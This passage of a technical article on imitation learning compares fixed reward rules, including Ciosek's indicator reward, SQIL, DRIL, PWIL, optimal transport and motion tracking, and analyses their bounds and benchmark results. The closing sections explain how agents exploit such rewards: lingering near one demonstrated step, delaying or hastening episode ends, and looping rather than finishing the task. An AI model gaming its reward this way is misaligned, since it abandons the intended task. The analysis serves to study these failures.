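The last step shows that such a high indicator reward implies a true reward close to the expert's. Because the expert has only one action per state, a reward of 1 means that the agent took the expert's action. The agent's history therefore consists of runs of agreement separated by unrewarded steps. During a run, the agent acts as the expert would from the same starting state, so its state distribution approaches the expert's. The bound on the remaining distance halves every τ steps, so the distances add up to at most 2τ however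 long the run lasts. Ciosek bounds each step's shortfall in expected reward by twice the distance, so the loss is at most 4τ per run.

Each unrewarded step can start at most one new run. If the agent goes unrewarded on a share κ of its steps, and in the worst case earns no true reward on any of them, its average true reward is at least

(1 − κ) × (expert's average reward) − 4τκ

This bound holds for every possible true reward, including one that is 1 exactly where the expert spends more time than the agent and 0 elsewhere. For that reward, the gap in reward between expert and agent equals the total variation distance, so the bound also applies to that distance.

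The argument also shows why the agent can't keep collecting rewards in one easy part of the task. To earn 1 on every step, it must keep taking the expert's actions, which lead it through all the states the expert visits, in the same proportions.

### What the numbers are worth

Suppose a task has 100 states and a mixing time of 5, and we want an error of at most 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.05. The first term in the maximum is 80,000 and the second is only about 1,660, so the requirement is 80,000 × 125 × 100, or one billion demonstrated steps. That is ten million steps per state, although one visit to a state is enough to show what a deterministic expert does there.

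The bound on the true reward is also pessimistic. If the agent disagrees with the expert on 1% of its steps and the expert earns 0.9 per step, the guaranteed reward is 0.99 × 0.9 − 4 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.691. Most of the loss comes from the last term, which subtracts the equivalent of 20 steps of full reward for every disagreement. The guaranteed reward falls to zero at about 4.3% disagreement.

Part of this pessimism comes from the proof. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap in expected reward can't exceed the total variation distance, but Ciosek's proof allows twice that. Removing the extra factor of two halves the last term and raises the guarantee from 0.691 to 0.791.

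The billion arises instead because the proof measures how accurately the demonstrations reproduce the expert's frequencies, when it only needs to measure how much of the expert's behaviour they leave out. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, show that with N independent demonstrations, the expected share of the expert's time spent in unseen states falls at least as fast as |S|/N, up to a constant. The distance between the demonstrations' whole distribution and the expert's typically shrinks only as 1/√N.

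In the example, the proof requires κ to be at most 0.1/21, or about 0.005, and 100/N reaches that level at about 21,000 independent samples. Successive steps of one long recording are not independent, so they reveal new states more slowly. *Missing Mass in Markov Chains* (Skorski, 2020) shows that this dependence reduces the effective number of samples by a factor proportional to the time the chain needs to reach any set of states where it spends at least half its time in the long run. Here that time is at most 4τ, or 20 steps. Unless the constant of proportionality is large, hundreds of thousands of steps should therefore give enough coverage on average. This rough estimate doesn't come with the 95% probability of the original guarantee.

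The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the indicator reward has the right target than for setting data requirements like the billion. With more data, the best policy approaches the expert, which nobody had shown for SQIL. Slow mixing may also cause problems, since doubling the mixing time multiplies the data the theorem requires by eight. The bound on the true reward holds for any policy that meets the assumptions, however it was trained, so the average indicator reward can measure progress when the true reward is unknown. Turning that average into a numerical guarantee requires the expert's mixing time, which is seldom known.

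The theorem also assumes that the reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy. It doesn't cover how much practice this takes or whether random exploration will find the rewarded pairs. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023) relaxes this assumption for agents that learn from a fixed batch of recorded steps. It reuses two of Ciosek's lemmas and separately bounds the error from an imperfectly trained policy and the error from too few expert steps. Ciosek advises against using the method where safety is critical without first checking that the assumptions hold.

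### Tests on simulated robots

Ciosek tested the method on four simulated robots from the PyBullet suite: Hopper, Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah. Their actions are continuous, so the experiments used the graded reward based on the nearest demonstrated pair. The theorem does not cover this reward. The experts were agents trained on the true reward for 2 million steps.

The five methods compared were the fixed reward, SQIL, GAIL, behavioural cloning and GMMIL. GMMIL is a relative of GAIL that uses a statistical distance between the agent's data and the expert's as its training signal. All except cloning used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and ran for 500,000 practice steps with five random seeds. The amount of demonstration data ranged from part of one episode to 16 episodes.

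With 16 episodes, every method except cloning worked well. With less data, the differences depended on the robot. GMMIL needed more demonstrations than the others on Hopper and Walker. On Ant, the fixed reward reached top performance with the least data and also learned from fewer practice steps; on the other robots it learned about as fast as the other methods. The fixed reward was competitive with the best alternative on every robot, so the results support Ciosek's case for it more for its simplicity than for its performance.

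Some details of the set-up may have held back the competing methods. GMMIL's distance was too slow to compute in full, so Ciosek used only the eight nearest points from each dataset. Ciosek also dropped the entropy term, which rewards spreading probability across several actions, from the policy update after finding that it made no difference. SQIL therefore ran without part of the soft algorithm that Reddy and colleagues designed it for.

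The fixed reward was faster than GAIL but not SQIL, which took 95 minutes on Hopper, compared with 99 for the fixed reward. GMMIL was the slowest at 449 minutes, even with the shortcut.

Ciosek also tested whether the fixed reward tracks the true one by evaluating the Hopper agent repeatedly during its first 50,000 training steps, averaging 100 runs each time. The two returns had a nearly linear relationship. This is encouraging, but it covers one robot early in training, when both returns have plenty of room to rise together. It doesn't show whether the fixed reward can distinguish a good policy from a slightly better one near the end of training.

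Later work suggests that these results may not carry over to other tasks. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested rewards based on distance to the nearest demonstrated state. These worked well when the agent learned from a fixed dataset. When the agent had to collect its own experience, it learned little or nothing unless the reward also compared its progress through the task with the expert's. These rewards ignore actions, so this is not a direct test of Ciosek's reward.

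### Why the method fails for a stochastic expert

A stochastic expert chooses between actions at random, in fixed proportions. Suppose that in some state the expert goes left or right with equal probability, and that both moves lead back to the same state. Both state-action pairs soon appear in the demonstrations, so both earn a reward of 1. An agent that always goes left then earns as much reward as one that copies the expert's mixture, so the reinforcement learning algorithm does not favor the mixture. If the true reward is 1 for going right and 0 for going left, the expert earns 0.5 per step on average, and the agent that always goes left earns nothing.

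The indicator reward records whether the expert ever took an action but not how often, so more data doesn't help. Wang and colleagues point out that the support of a stochastic expert may include every possible state-action pair, in which case unlimited data would make the reward 1 everywhere.

No other fixed reward makes the even mixture the only best policy either. If one direction earns more, always going that way is best, and if both earn the same, every policy is equally good. More generally, Ciosek points out that every task of this kind has an optimal deterministic policy, so a single run of reinforcement learning on a stationary reward cannot guarantee a match with a stochastic expert. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) extend this to other goals that depend on the whole state-action distribution, such as visiting all states as evenly as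 possible. For some of these goals, no stationary reward makes exactly the right policies optimal.

SQIL avoids the problem because its effective reward changes with the agent's behaviour. If the agent always goes left, the expert's share of visits to that pair is ½ / (½ + 1), so the effective reward for left falls to 1/3. Only the expert goes right, so the effective reward for right is 1, which gives the agent a reason to go right more often. When the agent goes each way half the time, both rewards are ½. The decay in reward that made SQIL's training less stable therefore also pushes the agent back towards the expert's proportions.

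This push doesn't guarantee that the policy matches the expert exactly. If the expert goes left 90% of the time, the soft policy from the previous section settles at about 60% left, because its tendency toward randomness partly offsets the reward. Weakening that tendency brings the figure closer to 90%.

Zahavy and colleagues give a general method for changing the reward during training, with a guarantee. After each round of training, the algorithm sets a new reward based on the average of all policies so far. If the goal is to minimise the squared distance to the expert's distribution, the reward for each pair is the expert's share minus the agent's average share, multiplied by two. After a first round of always going left, left earns −1 and right earns +1, so the next policy always goes right. The average over the two rounds is the even mixture. The method also works for other convex goals,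 but it requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem in every round, which a fixed reward was meant to avoid.

Another solution keeps the reward fixed and changes what the agent maximises. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, first clone the expert and then use the reward

r(s, a) = α log[q(a | s) / p(a | s)]

where q is the cloned policy, p is a default policy such as choosing uniformly at random, and α sets the scale. The agent maximises this reward minus a penalty for departing from the default policy. With the penalty, the best policy can be a mixture. For an expert who goes left 90% of the time, with α = 1, left earns log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and right earns log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. If the penalty has a weight of α, the best policy goes left exactly 90% of the time.

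The match is exact only at that weight. Watson and colleagues use a smaller weight to improve on the clone, and halving the weight in this example would raise the share of left moves to almost 99%. The method also depends on a trained policy, so its reward is a frozen model rather than a fixed rule and is only as accurate as the clone.

Stochastic experts are not much harder to imitate in principle. Rajaraman and colleagues analysed a clone that copies the expert's recorded action frequencies in every demonstrated state and chooses actions at random elsewhere. Its guarantee is only a factor of log N worse than the one for deterministic experts. The demonstrations contain the action frequencies the agent needs, but the indicator reward discards them.

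### The indicator reward in supervised fine-tuning

Behavioural cloning can itself be written as reinforcement learning with an indicator reward, as recent work on language models shows. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrated responses, so it is a form of cloning. Take the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action, with y* as the demonstrated response. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the direction in which fine-tuning changes the model's parameters as

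average of [1(y = y*) / π(y | x)] × ∇ log π(y | x)

where the average is over prompts and over responses sampled from the model, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to a response, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that makes that response more likely. This is a standard reinforcement learning update with two factors in place of the usual reward: an indicator of an exact match and a weight of 1/π.

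The weight compensates for how rarely the model produces the demonstrated response. If the model produces it once in 100 attempts, that attempt counts 100 times. *GFT* (2026) derives the same formula and calls fine-tuning a degenerate case of reinforcement learning, because only exact matches contribute. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows a looser connection, in which fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected exact-match reward.

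Wu and colleagues argue that the weight harms generalisation, because responses that are very unlikely under the model can cause very large updates. To fix this, they multiply the training loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability the model assigns to it. A demonstrated token with a probability of 1% then has a hundredth of its usual influence.

They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6 with the change. On Olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score from 15.9 to 12.6, while the change raised it to 27.1. All five models did better with the change, although LLaMA-3.2-3B only reached 4.7 instead of 3.2. This is still recorded-state training, because the model predicts each token from the demonstration's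 preceding text. The gains therefore don't come from learning to recover from its own mistakes.

Removing the weight can make the policy drop good answers when a prompt has several. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations for a prompt give answer A and 40% give answer B. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give them in those proportions. Without the weight, A gets an average reward of 0.6 and B gets 0.4, so the best policy always gives A. With the weight, the reward for an answer rises as the model gives it less often, much as SQIL's effective reward does, and this is how cloning preserves the expert's mixture.

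## Graded rewards for nearly matching the expert

With continuous actions, the indicator reward gives an exploring agent almost no signal to learn from, even if the rule tolerates small errors. Suppose the expert steers at 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1 and any value within 0.01 counts as a match. An agent that steers at random matches once in 100 attempts. A robot with five motors must match all five at once, which random actions achieve once in ten billion attempts.

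A graded reward gives partial credit for near misses. If the expert steered at 0.30 and the reward is 1 minus the squared error, steering at 0.50 earns 0.96 and steering at −0.50 earns 0.36, so the agent can improve gradually. States are continuous too, so the agent will rarely be in exactly the same state as the expert. The designer therefore has to choose how to measure closeness and which demonstrated step to compare the agent's step with.

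### Random Expert Distillation

The frozen reward model of Wang and colleagues avoids picking a demonstrated step. It scores a state-action pair by how closely a network g, trained on the demonstrations, reproduces the outputs of a fixed random network f:

r(s, a) = exp(−σ₁ L(s, a)), where L(s, a) = ‖g(s, a) − f(s, a)‖²

L is the squared prediction error and σ₁ is a scale parameter. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

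A small example shows why the error grows away from the data. Suppose every demonstrated pair is a point on the x-axis of a plane, and the random function is f(x, y) = ax + by. The data determine a but not b, because y is always 0. The linear predictor with the smallest weights that fit the data is ax, so its squared error is b²y², which is zero on the axis and grows with distance from it.

In the same example, the estimate fails if b happens to be 0, because the error is then zero everywhere. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving both networks several outputs, each acting as a separate random function. The error is also zero at the point (1000, 0), even if no demonstration went beyond x = 1. Some kernel methods provably avoid this second problem, but neural networks are not guaranteed to. Finally, if g were trained too well, it could reproduce f everywhere, and every pair would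 earn the full reward. Wang and colleagues did not see this happen with standard training methods.

The scale σ₁ determines how fast the reward falls as the error grows. The table shows the reward for three illustrative errors.

| Pair | Error L | σ₁ = 1 | σ₁ = 10 | σ₁ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Near miss | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |

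The agent gains little by imitating when σ₁ = 1, but when σ₁ = 100 all unfamiliar behaviour receives almost no reward, which brings back the exploration problem of the indicator reward. Wang and colleagues choose σ₁ so that most demonstrated pairs get a reward close to 1. This criterion rules out large values but not small ones, since a σ₁ near 0 gives every pair a reward close to 1.

The tests used five simulated robots with four demonstrations each. The method scored about the same as GAIL on Hopper (3,626 against 3,614) and better on Reacher, a robot arm (−10 against −32). On Walker2d its average was lower (4,481 against 4,878), but its scores varied far less, with a standard deviation of 21 against 2,848. On HalfCheetah it scored clearly lower (3,072 against 4,516).

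The method had to start from a cloned policy on HalfCheetah and Ant, while GAIL started from a random one. Its higher score on Ant, 3,553 against GAIL's 3,187, is therefore not a like-for-like comparison. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward gives the agent a better incentive to explore. If so, grading the reward only partly solves the exploration problem.

In a driving simulator, each method received one human demonstration and a cloned starting policy, and was scored on how far the car travelled without hitting an obstacle. On a track of length 7,485, Random Expert Distillation averaged 4,825 over five runs, compared with 1,033 for cloning and 795 for GAIL. Random Expert Distillation's reward dropped to nearly zero in collisions and near-collisions, which no demonstration contained. The method also penalized ending an episode in an unfamiliar state, so the fixed reward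 may not account for the whole gap. A variant with the same penalty did almost as well, reaching 4,378, after replacing the random network with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The exact source of the prediction error therefore seems to matter little.

### Disagreement among cloned policies

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (DRIL; Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) replaces the prediction error with disagreement among five behavioural clones, each trained on a random resample of the demonstrations. The clones should agree in states the expert visited and differ elsewhere, where the data doesn't determine their outputs. For a state s and action a, DRIL computes the variance of the five probabilities that the clones give to a. The reward is +1 if this variance is below the 98th percentile of the variances on the demonstrated state-action pairs, and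 −1 otherwise.

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that Random Expert Distillation scores the state and action jointly, while DRIL uses the probability of an action given the state. DRIL can therefore reward an action the expert never took in a state, if the clones agree that the action is wrong. In s1 of the chain from the first section, where the expert always went forward, the clones might give "turn" probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The variance is 0.00004, so turning earns +1. In u, which no demonstration covers, they might give "turn" probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The variance is 0.09, so both actions earn −1.

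The reward therefore encourages the agent to return to familiar states, but it is nearly the same for right and wrong actions in those states. DRIL relies on cloning to teach the right actions, alternating reinforcement learning updates with ordinary cloning updates on the demonstrations throughout training.

Brantley and colleagues show why the cloning loss is needed with a corridor of three states, s1, s2 and s3, where the goal is at s3. The demonstrator usually moves forward but steps back from s2 to s1 one time in ten. An agent that always steps back from s2 never reaches the goal, yet every step it takes occurs in the demonstrations. Random Expert Distillation therefore gives it the full reward, and so does the disagreement reward with enough data. Only the cloning loss favours going forward. Grading the reward does not remove the indicator reward's weakness with stochastic experts.

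The results on three Atari games with three demonstrations show the same division of labour:

| Method | Space Invaders | Breakout | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL | 556 | 287 | 2,033 |
| Disagreement reward without cloning | 102 | 78 | 538 |
| Cloning alone | 257 | 3 | 690 |
| DRIL with the raw variance as a cost | 422 | 71 | 1,266 |

Each half does poorly on its own, and the combination does far better. The two-valued reward also beats the raw variance. A version that uses one network with dropout (randomly switching off parts of it) instead of five clones scored 581, 205 and 2,125, so the method does not need a true ensemble. The gains were smaller on six continuous control tasks, where cloning was already strong. Among these, DRIL clearly improved on cloning only for a walking robot with five demonstrations or fewer. In a note to their code, Brantley, Sun and Henaff say that a normalisation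 bug made their demonstrations score lower than the published results of the agents that produced them.

Brantley and colleagues also proved a bound for tasks with discrete actions, using the raw variance. Over H decisions, DRIL costs at most 3uκεH more than the expert. Here ε is the error left by training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The coefficient κ is the smallest value, over all sets of states U, of

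(largest factor by which a policy can visit a state in U more often than the expert) / (smallest variance of the clones outside U)

κ is small if the expert covers the states an agent can easily reach and the clones disagree strongly everywhere else. In DRIL's worked example, κ is at most 12. Cloning's worst case grows with εH², so DRIL's bound is better when κ is well below H.

The bound is less useful when the clones agree too readily, as they did in a test on a harder task. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) first reproduced the Breakout result, with cloning scoring 5 and DRIL 355 from one demonstration. They then applied DRIL to the car-racing game, which combines images with continuous actions. They tried Gaussian policies, whose commands can exceed the car's limits and then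 need clipping, and Beta policies, which produce only valid commands.

With one demonstration, the best DRIL policy beat the best clone by 61% or 112%, depending on the expert. With 20 demonstrations, it was 6% better for one expert and 7% worse for the other. These figures come from the point in training when the policy scored highest in the game, which could not have been identified without the true reward. By the end of training, the best Gaussian policy's score had fallen from 802 to 218, below the 437 of the clone it started from. Larger ensembles and modified rewards did not stop the decline. Each figure comes from a single training run, but nearly every configuration declined.

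With the Beta policies, the reward stayed near +1 for most steps even while the car drove badly or left the track. An almost constant reward gives training no direction, so further training mostly moves the policy away from its cloned starting point. The disagreement formula may be partly responsible. For continuous actions, Petrazzini and Antonelo measure disagreement as aᵀΣa, where a is the agent's action and Σ is the covariance of the clones' predicted actions. If the agent neither steers nor uses the pedals, the measured disagreement is zero however much the clones differ, and gentle commands in general make it too low.

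### Distance to the nearest demonstrated step

Ciosek's graded reward involves no trained network:

r(s, a) = 1 − min d((s, a), (s′, a′))²

The minimum is over all demonstrated pairs (s′, a′), and d is the straight-line distance. An exact match earns 1, and the reward's lower limit depends on the size of the state-action space. The reward is always at least as high as an indicator reward rescaled to give every mismatch the worst possible value. An agent can therefore do well without ever matching exactly, so the indicator-reward guarantee doesn't carry over.

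The distance adds differences in metres, degrees and motor commands as if they were the same kind of quantity, so the choice of units determines what counts as close. For example, if the expert drives 2.0 metres from the kerb with a steering angle of 10°, Car A might differ only in being 2.1 metres from the kerb, and Car B only in steering at 11°. Car A is closer to the expert when position is measured in metres (a difference of 0.1 versus 1), but Car B is closer when it is measured in centimetres (10 versus 1).

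| Units | Reward for car A | Reward for car B |
|---|---|---|
| Metres and degrees | 0.99 | 0 |
| Centimetres and radians | −99 | 0.9997 |

The ranking has reversed even though the driving is the same. The number of dimensions has a similar effect. If a robot has 100 sensor readings and five motor commands, the readings can dominate the distance, so the agent loses little reward by taking the wrong action in a state that matches the expert's.

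A common remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. When Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) removed this step from a related method in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, performance dropped significantly on every task but one. Standardising gives the most weight to the quantities the expert varied least. This makes sense for the distance from the kerb, but less sense for a joint the expert had no reason to move, because a harmless movement there would greatly reduce the agent's reward.

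### Making every demonstrated step count

Under a nearest-neighbour reward, any number of agent steps can match the same demonstrated step. An agent that must match a deterministic expert exactly still has to perform the whole task, but an agent rewarded for near matches may not. A robot that is supposed to walk could stand still in a posture close to one frame of the demonstration and earn a good reward at every step.

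Optimal transport prevents this by requiring the agent's episode as a whole to account for every demonstrated step. The usual picture is of moving earth. Each of the agent's T steps is a pile of earth with a mass of 1/T, and each of the D demonstrated steps is a hole with room for 1/D. A coupling is a plan for moving all the earth into the holes, with θ(i, j) as the mass that goes from pile i to hole j. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

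W = minimum over θ of the sum of θ(i, j) × d(i, j) over all i and j

where d(i, j) is the distance between agent step i and demonstrated step j. Each agent step has its own share of this cost, and the reward for the step is minus that share:

r(i) = −Σ θ*(i, j) d(i, j), summed over j

where θ* is the cheapest plan. The rewards in an episode therefore add up to −W, so an agent that maximises them minimises its distance from the expert.

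Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the agent visits 0, 1 and 4. Every pile and hole has a mass of 1/3.

| Agent's position | Paired with | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | −2/3 |

The whole penalty falls on the step that went wrong. If the agent stays at 0 for all three steps, every step matches a demonstrated position exactly, so a nearest-neighbour reward gives it a perfect score. Under optimal transport, two of the three steps must be matched to the demonstrated positions 1 and 2, so the episode's penalty is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.

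Dadashi and colleagues tested this difference by letting any number of the agent's steps match the same expert step, which turns optimal transport back into nearest-neighbour matching. Performance fell significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. This is the clearest evidence that an agent lingering near part of a demonstration is a problem in practice.

### Pairing steps as they happen

The optimal transport plan depends on the whole episode, so the agent would have to wait until the end for its rewards. Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), the method of Dadashi and colleagues, instead matches each step immediately with the closest demonstrated steps that still have unmatched weight. If the episode and the demonstration are equally long, the rule finds the nearest remaining demonstrated step and removes it until the next episode.

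This greedy plan never has a smaller total distance than the best plan, and it can penalize the wrong step. Suppose the expert visits 0, 1 and 2 and the agent visits 0, 1.4 and 0.9. The greedy plan pairs 1.4 with 1, which leaves only 2 for the last step, so the distances are 0, 0.4 and 1.1. The best plan pairs 1.4 with 2 and 0.9 with 1, for distances of 0, 0.6 and 0.1. The greedy plan penalizes the last step most, although 0.9 is close to the expert's state 1.

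PWIL turns the cost c of a step into a positive reward:

r = α exp(−βTc / √(|S| + |A|))

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of state and action dimensions, and α and β are both 5. If |S| + |A| = 25, the reward is 5 exp(−d), where d is the average distance to the step's partners. The reward is 5 for a perfect match, 1.84 at a distance of 1 and 0.25 at a distance of 3.

PWIL's reward formula is fixed and involves no training, but the reward for a step depends on what the agent did earlier in the episode, because a demonstrated step can't be matched again once the agent has used it up. An agent that sees only its current state therefore can't fully predict the reward for its next step.

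Dadashi and colleagues compared PWIL with DAC, a more data-efficient relative of GAIL, on six simulated tasks. To make cloning harder, they kept only one in 20 steps of each demonstration in five of the tasks. PWIL finished ahead on four tasks, level on one and behind on one, although DAC learned faster on three. The largest difference was on Humanoid, where PWIL scored over 7,000 with a single demonstration. Standing scores 5,000, so the simulated body had learned to run. DAC did poorly on Humanoid despite an extensive search for good settings.

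Like SQIL, PWIL starts with a replay buffer full of demonstrated steps, each with the maximum reward. Leaving out these steps significantly reduced performance on Walker2d and Ant, so the transport reward doesn't fully explain PWIL's performance.

### Rewards for complete episodes

When episodes are already recorded, their steps can be paired with the expert's after the whole episode is known. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a large set of recorded episodes of mixed quality that carry no rewards. Its method, OTR, finds the best coupling between each episode and one expert demonstration, attaches the resulting rewards to the steps and passes the data to an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns only from recordings. OTR computes the coupling quickly with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a small bonus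 for spreading each step's mass over several expert steps. Labelling a million steps takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

The table shows total scores over nine datasets of simulated walking and running, with one expert demonstration. All four methods use the same learning algorithm.

| Source of the rewards | Total score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 692 |
| OTR | 686 |
| Reward model trained to recognise the expert's data | 589 |
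| Expert steps keep their true reward, all others get the minimum | 495 |

The scheme in the last row is close to SQIL's. It scores lowest because it treats good and bad recorded episodes alike, while OTR ranks them by how closely they follow the expert. With ten demonstrations, OTR scored 694. Training on OTR's rewards also did about as well as training on the true reward on maze and hand-manipulation tasks, although both scored close to zero on most of the hand tasks.

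This setting favours OTR in two ways. Luo and colleagues took the demonstrations from the best episodes of the same datasets, so the data always contained a close match to the expert. The agent also never had to discover good behaviour itself, which is where the nearest-state rewards that Dong and colleagues tested failed. Success on recordings is therefore weak evidence of success in closed-loop training.

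*Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on that case. In its method, OOPS, the rule computes the coupling and all the rewards after each practice episode. OOPS compares transitions (pairs of successive states) and needs no record of the expert's actions. The first two columns of the table show performance with one demonstration, as a fraction of the expert's. The last two show how OOPS's score changed after a single modification, using ten demonstrations.

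| Robot | OOPS | PWIL without actions | OOPS with greedy pairing | OOPS comparing single states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.98 | 0.91 | −15% | 0% |
| Walker2d | 0.95 | 0.71 | −8% | −34% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 0.01 | −45% | −1% |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.76 | −1% | 0% |
| Humanoid | 0.74 | 0.14 | −19% | −1% |

Greedy pairing clearly hurts, but it explains only part of the gap between the two methods, which also use different reinforcement learning algorithms and distances. PWIL's near-zero score on HalfCheetah is surprising, since Dadashi and colleagues reported non-trivial behaviour without actions on every robot. They also found that the distance computed by greedy pairing stays close to the true Wasserstein distance. This may be consistent with the losses in the table, because a pairing can get the total roughly right and still attribute it to the wrong steps.

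Computing rewards after each episode means that the same transition can earn different rewards in different episodes, depending on what else the agent did. OOPS nevertheless stores old episodes with their old rewards and keeps learning from them. Chang and colleagues justify this by assuming that every new policy is at least as good as the earlier ones, an assumption that does not always hold during training.

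The measure of distance also affects performance. OOPS takes the square root of the straight-line distance so that one large difference doesn't dominate the rest. Without the square root, performance fell by 23% on Humanoid but by less than 5% on the other robots. A strong Sinkhorn bonus blurs the pairing, and raising it to ten times its normal weight lowered performance by 59% on Hopper.

### When the order of steps matters

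Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 2, in that order, and the agent visits 1, 0 and 2. Each agent position matches an expert position exactly, so the Wasserstein distance is zero and the agent is not penalized for the wrong order. Comparing transitions does penalize it. The expert's transitions are 0→1 and 1→2, and the agent's are 1→0 and 0→2. If the distance between two transitions is the difference between their starts plus the difference between their ends, either way of pairing them gives an average distance of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

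On most robots, physics determines the order of states because it allows few ways to get from one posture to another. This may be why comparing single states made no difference on four of the five robots, though it lowered the score by a third on Walker2d. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference between robots to how each task's states and dynamics interact. Including the actions also helps, since the expert's action in a state largely determines the next state.

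Transitions only check the order locally. A stricter approach gives every step its own deadline.

### Tracking a recorded movement

Animators and robot designers often want an agent to reproduce one particular movement, such as a kick or a somersault. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard reward for this in *DeepMimic*, which trains simulated characters from recorded movements. At time t, the reward compares the character's pose with the recorded pose at the same time t:

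r(t) = exp(−k × sum over joints of (recorded rotation − actual rotation)²)

The constant k sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. With k = 2, a total squared error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.82, an error of 1 gives 0.14, and an error of 3 gives 0.002. DeepMimic also uses terms of the same form for joint velocities, hand and foot positions, and the centre of mass, and sums the terms with fixed weights.

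The reward compares the agent's state with the recorded state at the same time step, so there is no need to search for a matching state. An agent that visits 1, 0 and 2 when the recording has 0, 1 and 2 is wrong at the first two steps, and with k = 1 it earns 0.37, 0.37 and 1. Standing still doesn't earn a high reward either, because the recorded state keeps changing.

The same strictness means the reward penalizes errors in timing. If a character walks perfectly but half a stride late, it still passes through nearly all the recorded poses, so optimal transport would barely penalize it. A tracking reward would penalize it throughout, because it compares each pose with a recorded one in which the opposite leg is forward. Dadashi and colleagues point out that this makes tracking hard to use when episodes start in varying states, since the recording then fits only some of them. They also note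 that DeepMimic adds a separate reward for the task itself and relies on hand-picked features, so someone has to know in advance which aspects of the movement matter.

Like OTR and OOPS, tracking rewards compare states and ignore actions. This is often the only option for animated characters and humanoid robots, because the recording may show a person, whose muscles do not correspond to the robot's motors. Comparing states also lets the agent use different actions to reach the right pose, which is useful if its body is heavier or weaker than the expert's.

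Rewarding states instead of actions requires more exploration. With an action reward, the agent learns immediately whether a command was close to the expert's, whereas with a state reward it has to find out which commands produce the right result. Recordings without actions also prevent the use of two shortcuts that helped other methods: starting from a cloned policy, as Random Expert Distillation did on its harder tasks, and filling the replay buffer with the expert's steps, as PWIL does.

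### The rules compared

| Rule | What it compares | What it computes beforehand | What needs tuning | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Expert Distillation | A state-action pair with all demonstrated pairs, through a network's prediction error | A predictor network | σ₁ and the networks | The error is low on unfamiliar pairs, or the reward is nearly the same everywhere |
| DRIL | The predictions of several clones with one another | The clones and a variance threshold | Threshold, number of clones, balance with cloning updates | The clones agree where the expert never went, so the reward stays at +1 |
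| Nearest neighbour | Each step with the closest demonstrated pair | Nothing, or a scale for each dimension | Units of each dimension | The agent lingers near one demonstrated step |
| PWIL | Each step with the closest demonstrated pairs not yet used up | A scale for each dimension | α, β and the distance | An early pairing leaves a good later step with a poor partner |
| OTR | The states of a recorded episode with those of a demonstration | Rewards for every recorded step | Distance and scaling of the rewards | The right states in the wrong order earn the full reward |
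| OOPS | The transitions of a finished episode with those of a demonstration | Nothing | Distance and Sinkhorn bonus | Rewards arrive only after the episode, and stored ones go out of date |
| Motion tracking | The pose at time t with the recorded pose at time t | Nothing | Features, their weights and k | A correct movement at the wrong time earns little |

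## What happens to the reward when an episode ends

An agent receives an agreement reward at every step, so its return depends on the number of steps as well as on how well each one matches the expert. If the agent's actions can end the episode, the sign of the reward therefore affects what it learns. The rewards in Random Expert Distillation, PWIL and motion tracking are never negative, so an extra step can't lower the return and usually raises it. This gives the agent an incentive to delay the end of the episode (survival bias). A reward of 0 for a demonstrated step and −1 for any other gives it an incentive to end the episode early (termination bias), because extra steps can lower the return but never raise it. Both biases arise because the agent conventionally receives zero after the episode ends, which is worse than a positive reward and better than a negative one.

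### A loop that pays better than finishing

Take the chain from the first section, with the indicator reward and γ = 0.9, and add an action, "back", that leads from s3 straight to s1. The expert never goes back, so this action earns 0. As before, an agent that copies the expert earns 2.71. Another agent could move forward twice, go back and repeat this forever. Each round earns 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9 and counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 times as much as the one before, so the total is

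1.9 / (1 − 0.729) = 1.9 / 0.271 = 7.01

The best policy for this reward therefore never finishes the task. Without the extra action, the agent would have to return through u, which takes one more step, but it would still earn 5.52 from the loop.

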